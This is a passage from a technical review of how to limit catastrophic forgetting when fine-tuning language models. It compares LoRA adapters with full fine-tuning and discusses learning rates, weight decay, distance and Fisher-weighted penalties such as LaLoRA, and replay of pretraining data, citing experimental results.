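A few hundred demonstrations easily satisfy the capacity condition, so there is little reason to expect an adapter to learn less from them than full fine-tuning would. But the supervised experiments measured only loss, not forgetting, and an adapter that follows the same path as full fine-tuning might well forget as much.

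### Why the studies disagree

#### Learning rate

Biderman and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate matters a great deal. They trained on code, mathematics and Tülu-v2-mix, a general instruction dataset with about 326,000 examples. The table compares full fine-tuning with the rank-256 adapter after two epochs on each dataset. For code, full fine-tuning used the learning rate that scored best in their search.

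| Training data | Rate for full fine-tuning | Rate for LoRA | Retained score, LoRA minus full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | +8.0 points |
| Mathematics | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | +0.8 points |
| Tülu-v2-mix | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | −0.7 points |

The adapter's advantage was large where full fine-tuning used a high rate and disappeared where it used a low one. The table does not prove that the rate was responsible, because the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, code is probably the least like the model's pretraining text.

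*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tests the explanation more directly. Using only the learning rate that gave the best target score, the study reproduced the finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Across many rates, however, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less at a lower rate, and there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that beat LoRA on both measures. These runs used the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which reduces forgetting according to the study, so the results may be less favourable to full fine-tuning with a different optimiser.

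*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the methods at equal amounts of learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B was taught facts using rank-16 adapters on its attention matrices, and the paper counts how many questions the model learned and how many it forgot.

| Dataset | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| MedQA | 27.1% | 27.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
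| ARC-C | 32.1% | 32.1% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| CSQA | 31.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

LoRA forgot roughly the same amount in every case. The experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent and only one learning rate, so it is weak evidence for what happens with Adam.

A poor learning rate may also have made adapters seem to learn less, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts by safety and found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points at learning rates fixed in advance. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 lower, so the poor rate could account for the whole gap.

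#### Number of epochs

In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, adapters usually needed more epochs than full fine-tuning to reach their best score. If the two are compared after the same number of epochs, the adapter may therefore be near its peak while the fully fine-tuned model is well past its own.

On Tülu-v2-mix, full fine-tuning reached its best retained score, 66.0%, after two epochs, higher than any of the adapters. By six epochs its score had fallen to 62.1%, the lowest of the four, while the rank-16 adapter scored 65.7%. The difference between these two methods would be smaller if each were stopped at its best checkpoint than if both were trained for 16 epochs.

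#### Rank and scale

Rank alone is not a reliable way to control forgetting, because it had opposite effects in different experiments. In Biderman and colleagues' study, a lower rank usually meant less forgetting, but also less learning. In the six-task sequence by Shuttleworth and colleagues, forgetting was greatest at low ranks. A low rank gives the adapter fewer directions to change, but training may then make larger changes in each.

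The studies also set the scale differently. Biderman and colleagues used $\alpha = 2r$, whereas Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues used $\alpha = 32$. With Adam, the size of the first updates depends on the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate. At rank 64, this product is $32 \times 0.001 = 0.032$ in O'Neill and colleagues' recipe and $128 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.026$ in Biderman and colleagues' recipe for code. The recipes are therefore more alike than their fivefold difference in learning rate implies, although the optimisers differed. Combining $\alpha = 128$ with a learning rate of 0.001 would make the product four times as large as in O'Neill and colleagues' recipe.

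#### Starting model and tests

Biderman and colleagues tested a base model on multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Neill and colleagues tested whether models that could already follow instructions still did so when generating text. A model fine-tuned with an adapter could well keep answering common-sense questions correctly but stop following instructions such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

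How much adapters help may also depend on how far the new task is from the model's earlier training. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found similar forgetting with LoRA and full fine-tuning. It suggests that translation needs only a small change in models that can already translate, whereas code needs a larger one. If so, adapters would help least when the starting model is already good at something close to the target task.

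None of these studies varied all the factors together, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement each factor explains. The evidence is most direct for the learning rate. On a small dataset, an adapter will probably learn about as well as full fine-tuning, but it may not forget less.

### Choosing the rank, scale and learning rate

Adapters have more settings than full fine-tuning, but most of these settings matter little when there are few demonstrations. For example, training on 500 demonstrations for three epochs in batches of 16 takes about 94 steps.

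**Rank.** She can start at rank 16 or 32. With 5,000 examples and $\alpha = 32$, O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was higher than at rank 64 by 0.006 to 0.010 nats at rank 8, 0.003 to 0.006 nats at rank 16, and less than 0.003 nats at rank 32. Rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats in three of four cases and was slightly worse in the other. With 50 validation examples, she could not detect even the largest of these differences. Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 where memory allows, but they base this on programming data, which gives the model far more to learn.

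**Layers.** The adapter should cover all the weight matrices rather than only those for attention. Thinking Machines found this even with small datasets.

It helps to keep one rule for the scaling parameter $\alpha$ while tuning the learning rate. With $\alpha = 32$, the $1/r$ in the formula makes the best rate nearly independent of rank. This is because $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 terms whose first updates have the same expected size, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Setting $\alpha = 2r$ cancels the $1/r$, so higher ranks may need lower rates. Biderman and colleagues had to halve their learning rate at rank 256 to keep training stable.

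The learning rate deserves most of the tuning effort. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for adapters was about 10 times that for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. A short run needs a higher rate because $B$ starts at zero, and changes to $A$ have little effect until $B$ has grown. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with a best rate of 0.001 for models of every size.

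These ratios are for the learning rates that minimise loss, not forgetting. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA had the lowest average forgetting of six adapter methods in nine of 12 settings. But in one setting, the search for the best task score selected an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, and it forgot the most.

She could therefore try 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 with $\alpha = 32$, and keep the lowest rate whose answers on the target task are nearly as good as the best. She should avoid 0.003, where some of O'Neill and colleagues' larger models became unstable. A rate of 0.0001 may be too low for a single epoch. At that rate, their model had a lower loss with a constant schedule than with cosine decay, which suggests that the model had not finished learning. More epochs might fix this.

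Small batches are safer for training low-rank adapters. In tests on 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that large batches raised the loss more for adapters than for full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank did not help. The gap between the two methods was small with batches of 32.

If general ability still falls too far, other options are dropout inside the adapter, weight decay, or a penalty such as LaLoRA. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), LaLoRA improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

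Regardless of these results, an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can remove it and recover the starting model exactly. A server can keep one copy of the model in memory with several adapters and use each only for its own task. If the product can distinguish support questions from general requests, it can send the general requests to the starting model, where no forgetting has occurred. This works only while the adapters stay separate. Merging each adapter into the weights before training the next led to rapid forgetting in Shuttleworth and colleagues' six-task experiment.

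## Weight decay and penalties on distance from the starting weights

Weight decay and distance penalties limit how much a model changes during fine-tuning, whereas low-rank adapters restrict only the directions of change. Weight decay is a standard setting in AdamW, but it has almost no effect in a short full fine-tuning run. A distance penalty, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values, has preserved general ability in a few experiments with adapters, though a lower learning rate might have worked as well.

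### How much weight decay shrinks the weights

AdamW updates each weight by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is the weight decay, with strength $\lambda$. It is called "decoupled" because AdamW applies it separately from the gradient. If a developer instead added $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the gradient, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than others.

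Leaving the gradient term aside, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps at a constant rate, the weight has shrunk by a fraction

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx 1-e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

The table gives this fraction for $\lambda = 0.1$, a common value. The shorter run is three epochs on 500 demonstrations in batches of 16.

| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Shrinkage of each trained weight | Shrinkage of the product $BA$ |
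|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 94 | 0.009% | – |
| Adapter | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10% | 18% |
| Adapter | 0.001 | 94 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Cosine decay to zero roughly halves all of these figures.

In full fine-tuning, the gradient term is far larger than the decay term. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the gradient can move a weight by about 0.00001 in one step. If the weight is 0.02, decay moves it by 0.00000002, 500 times less.

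Stronger weight decay would not help to preserve the starting model, because it pulls weights towards zero, not towards their starting values. If a weight starts at 0.020 and training lowers it to 0.019, decay pulls it even further from 0.020. Shrinking the weights by 10% in 94 steps would require a decay of about 110, which would also shrink the values learned in pretraining by 10%.

Weight decay has a different effect on an adapter. It shrinks $A$ and $B$, and therefore the change $BA$, so it acts as a mild penalty on distance from the starting weights. At the usual strength of 0.1, it removes only about 2% of the change in a run of 94 steps. To match the 18% removed in the longer run, the developer would have to raise the decay to about 1.

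### What happened when researchers varied it

A toy model provides the clearest argument for stronger regularisation in fine-tuning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) draw a pretraining vector $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ of 400 random numbers, then add a random change of variance 0.1 to each number to get a fine-tuning vector $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Each example has 400 random inputs $x$ and a label equal to $\theta^\top x$ plus noise of variance 1.

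The model first fits many pretraining examples by least squares, which recovers $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ almost exactly. It then fits a correction $\delta$ to the errors that remain on $n$ fine-tuning examples. With ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared size, the correction minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \hat\theta_{\text{PT}}^\top x_i - \delta^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

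Without the penalty and with fewer than 400 examples, the correction can match every label exactly, including the noise, and the error can exceed that of random guessing. In theory, the best penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true correction, $1/0.1 = 10$. This is the same rule as in the early-stopping example, but for a sum over examples instead of an average. The best ridge penalty also gave a much lower error than the best amount of replay.

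Kotha and Liang tested weight decay as a possible counterpart to ridge regression in language models. In a model with 150 million weights, changing the decay strength had a small, noisy effect on target loss, and replay did better. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on demonstrations of web navigation, where the baseline scored 32.9%. Tuning the weight decay improved accuracy by less than 2%, compared with up to 4.5% for replay. They conclude that researchers need to rethink how they regularise fine-tuning.

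The disappointing result probably reflects the form of weight decay used more than a weakness of ridge regression. In the toy model, $\delta$ is the change from the pretrained fit, so the ridge penalty keeps the weights close to $\hat\theta_{\text{PT}}$. AdamW's decay instead pulls the weights towards zero.

The decay was also too weak to matter much in the smaller experiment. The model saw 4 million tokens of target data 32 times over roughly the last 32 of 1,024 steps, while the learning rate was falling to zero. By the formula above, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by only about 0.15% over those steps. A distance penalty of useful strength would be a fairer test of what the toy model predicts.

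Jain and colleagues similarly found that the best of three decay strengths gave about the same win rate as no decay. All of these results concern the target task, so they don't show whether decay changes how much a model forgets. This is thin evidence, but results from pretraining can't replace tests of decay in fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), for instance, pretrained versions of a model with about a billion weights using decay strengths from 0 to 1.0, then fine-tuned each with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. That design tests how decay in pretraining prepares a model for fine-tuning, not which decay strength to use in fine-tuning.

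Weight decay also removes much more of a weight's original value in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because pretraining runs are far longer. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay alone would remove 95% of that value over 100,000 steps, so gradient updates have to keep restoring whatever is useful.

### Pulling towards the starting weights

A distance penalty adds to the loss

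$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, apply it as a separate step after the ordinary update, much as AdamW applies weight decay. If $\tilde\theta_t$ is the weight vector after the ordinary update, then

$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \eta\lambda\,(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

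Each step cancels a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the distance travelled so far. With $\theta_0 = 0$, this would be ordinary weight decay.

They prove a limit on how far the weights can go. For squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert \le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, and $C$ depends on the model's initial error and on how strongly its outputs respond to its weights. Without a penalty, the limit is $Ct$, which keeps growing as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds $C/\lambda$.

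The formula also shows roughly how large $\lambda$ must be. The penalty has little effect until $\lambda t$ approaches 1. For 300 steps at a rate of 0.00001, $t$ is only 0.003, so a penalty of 0.1 would lower the limit by about 0.015%. A developer who copied the usual weight-decay value would therefore conclude that distance penalties do nothing. Halving the limit would take a penalty of about 530, or about 5 for an adapter trained at 0.001. A reasonable first value is $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, the strength that early stopping implicitly applies, which lowers the limit by 37%.

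These values apply only when the penalty is applied as a separate step. If it is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient. Once a model has memorised a small dataset, the gradient from the demonstrations shrinks, and even a weak penalty can then make up most of the total gradient. Adam would scale up this small gradient and take steps of nearly normal size back towards the starting weights. The same $\lambda$ can therefore have a negligible effect in one implementation and a strong effect in the other.

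#### Tests on small classifiers

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using rank-8 adapters. The model classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical (CoLA) and texts as positive or negative (SST-2).

| $\lambda$ | CoLA, distance moved | CoLA, accuracy | SST-2, distance moved | SST-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 91.6% |
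| 0.5 | 0.69 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 89.3% |

At $\lambda = 10$, the weights moved 64% less on CoLA and 87% less on SST-2 than in ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no change in accuracy. Only the strongest penalty clearly reduced accuracy. Much of the movement in ordinary fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

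The version they tested is more lenient than the formula, because it pulls a weight back towards its starting value only when the gradient of the loss already points that way. It leaves the weight alone while moving further away still reduces the loss. This keeps the penalty from working directly against learning, but a weight can still move far from its starting value if training on the demonstrations keeps moving it in that direction.

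Their main theoretical interest is in linearity. Close to the starting weights, a model's output is approximately its original output plus a linear function of the change in weights. Fine-tuning then becomes a form of linear regression, and arguments like the one for ridge regression should carry over to language models. The tests support this only in part. On CoLA, the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation narrowed as the penalty grew, from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 at the strongest. On SST-2, the gap first widened from 2.79 to 3.40 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and it fell below 2.79 only at $\lambda = 5$ and above.

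The sweep did not measure forgetting, and Joshi and colleagues found that a shorter distance from the starting weights does not guarantee less forgetting. This may be because the plain distance counts changes to all weights equally, although changing some weights does far more damage than changing others.

### Giving important weights a larger penalty

The Fisher-weighted penalty takes this into account:

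$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher value $F_i$ is large if small changes to weight $i$ strongly affect the probabilities the model gives to text it already handles well. A developer estimates it before fine-tuning, in three steps:

1. Collect text that exercises the abilities to be preserved.
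2. Run the starting model on it and compute the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight.
3. Square each gradient and average over the text.

If one weight has a Fisher value of 0.5 and another 0.001, moving the first by 0.01 adds as much to the loss as moving the second by 0.22. Training can still change both weights, but it will make most of its changes where they do little harm. For small changes, a version of the penalty that also includes interactions between weights is approximately a KL penalty.

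#### Memory

Weight decay needs no extra memory, whereas a distance penalty needs a copy of the starting weights, and the Fisher-weighted form also needs one more number for each weight. These additions take up a lot of memory in full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* gives a figure of 48 GB for fully fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights in 32-bit precision, before counting activations. The copy would add 12 GB and the Fisher values another 12 GB.

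The penalty adds very little memory and time when training an adapter. The rank-16 adapter in that study has about 4.6 million weights, so both sets of numbers take about 37 MB. The measured memory overhead was 40 MB, and computing the penalty took 0.006 seconds of a training step that lasted about 0.8 seconds.

### LaLoRA

LaLoRA applies the Fisher-weighted penalty to low-rank adapters. It adapts elastic weight consolidation, an older method for learning tasks in sequence that penalises changes to a whole network. LaLoRA is named after the Laplace approximation, which treats each starting weight as the centre of a bell curve that is narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The penalty comes from keeping each weight close to the centre of its curve.

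The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, for 15 epochs on GSM8K, with adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so the researchers instead estimated the Fisher values from one batch of four examples from each of WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Biderman and colleagues had used these benchmarks to measure forgetting. The researchers used average accuracy on the same three benchmarks to measure what the model had retained.

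The table compares LaLoRA with a plain penalty on the distance between the adapter's weights and their starting values. Each score is an average over three random seeds.

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Retained score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA | 1 | 62.7% | 26.2% |
| LaLoRA | 100 | 64.0% | 24.6% |
| LaLoRA | 1,000 | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA | 10,000 | 65.2% | 25.8% |
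| LaLoRA | 100,000 | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| LaLoRA | 1,000,000 | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Plain distance | 0.00001 | 62.4% | 26.2% |
| Plain distance | 0.0005 | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Plain distance | 0.001 | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| Plain distance | 0.01 | 65.7% | 19.1% |
| Plain distance | 0.1 | 65.7% | 18.4% |

At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, one of the values that validation runs selected for the least forgetting, LaLoRA retained 4 points more than an ordinary adapter but scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K. The retained score rose steadily with $\lambda$, while the GSM8K score fluctuated by about a point, within the variation between seeds, until the strongest penalty lowered it by 2.5 points.

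The plain penalty prevented forgetting just as well as LaLoRA, but its GSM8K score was lower (19.1% compared with 24.9% when both methods had a retained score of 65.7%).

This advantage was smaller or absent in other experiments. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the plain penalty reached a retained score of 65.7% and a target-task score of 7.6%, while LaLoRA reached 65.9% and 6.6%. Target-task scores this low make the methods hard to compare. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, both penalties raised the retained score from 61.6% to more than 70%. LaLoRA scored 40.9% on the target task, compared with 35.6% for the plain penalty and 34.9% for the unpenalised adapter. Either penalty alone prevented most of the forgetting in these experiments, but LaLoRA usually allowed more learning on the target task.

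#### Which weights LaLoRA protects

The Fisher values may explain less of that difference than it appears. The researchers estimate them before training, when $B$ is still zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero. Every weight in $A$ therefore has a Fisher value of exactly zero, whatever text they use for the estimate.

The LaLoRA paper's own analysis is consistent with this. It sorts the adapter's weights into three groups by Fisher value, and the lowest group contains 2,752,512 weights with a value of exactly zero, which is the number of weights in $A$ for a model of that shape. LaLoRA therefore penalises changes to $B$ only. The plain penalty also keeps $A$ close to its random starting values, which do nothing to preserve the model's abilities. Testing a plain penalty on $B$ alone would show how much the Fisher values themselves contribute.

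In the same analysis, the most important tenth of the weights changed by an average of 0.00013 with LaLoRA and 0.0145 without it. The middle group changed by an average of 0.0009 with LaLoRA and 0.0201 without it. The weights in $B$ therefore moved at least 20 times less with LaLoRA, but the model learned GSM8K about as well.

This suggests that the ordinary adapter was making much larger changes than it needed to, and a lower learning rate might have fixed that without a penalty. The researchers tried rates of 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, each with a different batch size, and picked 0.0005 because it gave the best target accuracy. As in Joshi and colleagues' comparison with SDFT, that choice may make the rival method look better than it is.

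Training for fewer epochs might also have narrowed the gap. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary adapter scored highest on GSM8K at epoch 7, when its retained accuracy had fallen by about 5.4 points. By epoch 15, retained accuracy had fallen further with no improvement on GSM8K.

#### Choosing the surrogate data

The penalty can protect only the abilities that the surrogate text exercises, but in this study a rough match between the two was enough. Fisher values estimated from WinoGrande alone or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, though using all three worked best. Two batches from each benchmark gave a slightly better trade-off than one. More elaborate estimates that included interactions between weights did no better than the simple version.

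However, the three benchmarks are similar and all multiple-choice, so the experiments do not test whether common-sense questions would also protect a model's ability to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests when it writes freely. To keep those abilities, a developer should include instructions and refusals in the surrogate text, then test both abilities separately after training.

A developer training an adapter could reasonably start with a lower learning rate, then add a plain penalty on $B$, which needs no surrogate data but does require trying several strengths. LaLoRA needs a wider search because the size of the Fisher values depends on the model and the text, and the useful values of $\lambda$ ranged over several powers of ten.

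If she collects surrogate text for LaLoRA, she could instead train on it alongside the demonstrations. LaLoRA's comparisons do not include this alternative, so it is unclear whether a dozen examples are more useful for estimating the penalty or for training.

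## Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data

Replay mixes text similar to the data from an earlier training stage into the demonstrations. It has greatly reduced forgetting in most experiments, and in some it also improved results on the target task. A KL penalty on the model's outputs can have much the same effect without extra text, but a strong penalty also limits learning.

### The mixed loss and its cost

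Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples, the replay fraction, comes from pretraining text and the rest are demonstrations. On average, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}$ is the next-token loss on pretraining text. Dividing by $1-\rho$ does not move the minimum, and gives

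$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}$$

This is the textbook form of regularisation, with the pretraining loss as the penalty and a strength of $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$.

The quadratic example used for early stopping shows what this penalty does. Along one direction, let the target loss have curvature $h$ and the pretraining loss curvature $k$, and suppose that the starting weight minimises the pretraining loss. The minimum of the mixed loss then lies a fraction

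$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda k}$$

of the way from the starting weight to the minimum of the target loss. A plain distance penalty would give $h/(h+\lambda)$, so replay works like a distance penalty that is stronger where the earlier text is more sensitive. At $\rho = 0.01$, the weight covers 91% of the way if the pretraining loss curves ten times as steeply as the target loss, but only 9% if it curves 1,000 times as steeply. The Fisher-weighted penalty has the same aim, but replay does not require the developer to estimate which weights matter.

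Mixing in pretraining text requires more training steps. On average, only $(1-\rho)T$ of the examples in a run of $T$ steps are demonstrations, so making the same number of passes over the demonstrations takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps.

| Replay fraction $\rho$ | Replay examples per demonstration | Steps, compared with no replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 times |
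| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 times |
| 0.875 | 7 | 8 times |

A 94-step run would grow to 188 steps at $\rho = 0.5$, which is still short. If the developer kept the run at 94 steps, the model would make half as many passes over the demonstrations, and she could not separate the effect of replay from the effect of stopping early.

### How much replay prevents forgetting

Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mix, and there were 1,500 runs in total. In every run, the validation loss on the target text followed a U-shaped curve. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text at the point where the validation loss was lowest.

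Making pretraining text 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. The lowest validation loss was about the same as without pretraining text, but took more steps to reach. When target text was scarce, adding a little pretraining text sometimes lowered this loss, especially in small models, but adding too much raised it again.

A formula fitted to these runs predicts the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

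$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{b}}{\big((1+B\rho)N\big)^{a}} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $N$ is the number of weights. The other constants are positive and differ between kinds of text. Forgetting increases with $D$ because a larger dataset takes more steps to reach the lowest validation loss. It decreases with $N$, and replay has the same effect in the formula as increasing $N$. For arXiv papers, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as using a model 6.4 times the size.

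The table applies the formula to a model with 334 million weights and 3 million fine-tuning tokens. The published constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

| Target text | Rise in pretraining loss, no replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths exercises | 0.20 nats | 0.06 nats |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.19 nats | 0.07 nats |
| arXiv papers | 0.13 nats | 0.08 nats |
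| GitHub code | 0.12 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Wikipedia | 0.08 nats | 0.07 nats |

Replay helps most with the maths exercises, which are very unlike the pretraining text, and least with Wikipedia. With replay, nearly all of the remaining rise in pretraining loss is the constant $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant rate above the final rate of pretraining, which undoes some of the benefit of the earlier learning-rate decay however much replay is used.

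The formula's average error is 0.49% of the pretraining loss, or about 0.015 nats when the loss is 3. That is accurate enough to predict the difference replay makes for the maths exercises, but not for Wikipedia.

#### Why 1% may be too little for a small project

In one run with 1% replay, validation loss was lowest after about 1,800 steps, with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. By then the model had trained on about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. A developer who fine-tunes for three epochs on 500 demonstrations of 500 tokens each uses only 750,000 tokens of demonstrations, so 1% replay would add about 15 examples of the same length. To reach 600,000 tokens of pretraining text, she would need a replay fraction of about 44%.

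She may not need that much, because a shorter run also gives the model less time to forget. But 15 examples cover very little of what a model can do, and most batches would contain none of them. The experiments with 1,000 demonstrations described below used at least one replay example per demonstration.

The pool of replay text can be fairly small. Bethune and colleagues limited it to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens for their smallest model. When there was little fine-tuning data, a very small pool worked as well as a large one. With much more fine-tuning data, the run was so long that the model saw the small pool many times and overfitted to it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

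### Better results on the target task

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve results on new examples of the target task, even though it spends training steps on unrelated text. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of web pages, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions (Flan), mathematics (FineMath) or code (StarCoder). Every model trained on about 4 billion tokens in total, so those with more replay had a shorter pretraining stage. For the comparison without replay, they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs.

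They express the improvement as data efficiency, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fit a curve that predicts its validation loss from the amount of target data.
2. Use the curve to find how much target data the reference would need to match the loss of each method.
3. Divide the amount for replay by the amount for ordinary fine-tuning.

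At the best replay fraction, data efficiency improved by a factor of 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. A factor of 1.87 means that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 87% more target data to reach the same loss.

These models were too small to score above chance on benchmarks, so the evidence comes from validation loss, which can be a poor guide to the quality of answers. Two tests on Llama models with 8 billion weights used accuracy instead. In the first, replay improved accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5%. General instruction data worked better as replay than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset, which suggests that the gain did not come from extra practice at the task. In the second, Kotha and Liang trained a base model on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying general web text raised its accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by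 up to 2%.

Both figures come from the best of several replay fractions, so they may be slightly too high. The web-navigation runs without replay also trained for fewer steps, and they used an earlier paper's settings except in a separate test of weight decay.

#### When the target is rare in pretraining

Replay helped most when the model had seen little or no target data before fine-tuning. In a second set of experiments, Kotha and Liang moved part of the target data into pretraining. For code, the replay fraction mattered a great deal when all the data was saved for the final stage, but when 75% of it was moved into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. Mathematics and instructions showed a similar trend.

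C4 excludes most code, yet code gained the least from replay in the main experiment and tolerated the least of it, so the rarity finding does not mean that replay helps most when the target is least like the pretraining text. That finding comes from varying how much of the same target data the model had already seen, whereas comparing code with instructions also varies how similar the target is to the pretraining text.

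In the same experiments, which used a single learning-rate schedule for pretraining and fine-tuning, replay alone improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.06 for instructions and 1.85 for mathematics. Moving some of the target data into pretraining as well raised these factors to 4.80 and 2.49, but gave no further gain for code. Developers who pretrain their own models therefore have a reason to use some of the scarce data before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a downloaded model cannot recover this extra gain.

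#### Why replay might help

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. The first is that the training loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and that replay helps by making the change of data less abrupt and giving the model more steps to recover. They have not established that the jump does lasting harm.

The second is overfitting. In their toy regression, the model learns a correction $\delta$ to its pretrained weights from a few noisy examples. A replayed pretraining example needs no correction, so its error is only noise $\epsilon$. With noise of variance 1, its expected contribution to the loss is

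$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon - \delta^\top x)^2\big] = 1 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Adding $m$ such examples therefore has, on average, the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength $m$ on the size of the correction. This helps explain why a ridge penalty worked better than replay in the toy model. The best penalty strength was 10, but ten replayed examples constrain only ten of the 400 directions, and each adds noise.

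### Replacements for private pretraining data

Most companies that release a model's weights do not release its training data, so Kotha and Liang recommend approximating the data from the most recent training stage. For a base model, this is web text, and they used the open collection SlimPajama in the Basque test. For an instruction-tuned model, it is instructions with good answers, and they used the public datasets OpenHermes and UltraChat for web navigation.

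The distinction matters because the derivation above assumes that the starting weights minimise the loss on the replayed text. An instruction-tuned model's weights no longer minimise its pretraining loss, so training it on raw web text could make it behave more like a base model again. Training it on public instruction data may instead replace its own style with that of the people or other models that wrote the answers.

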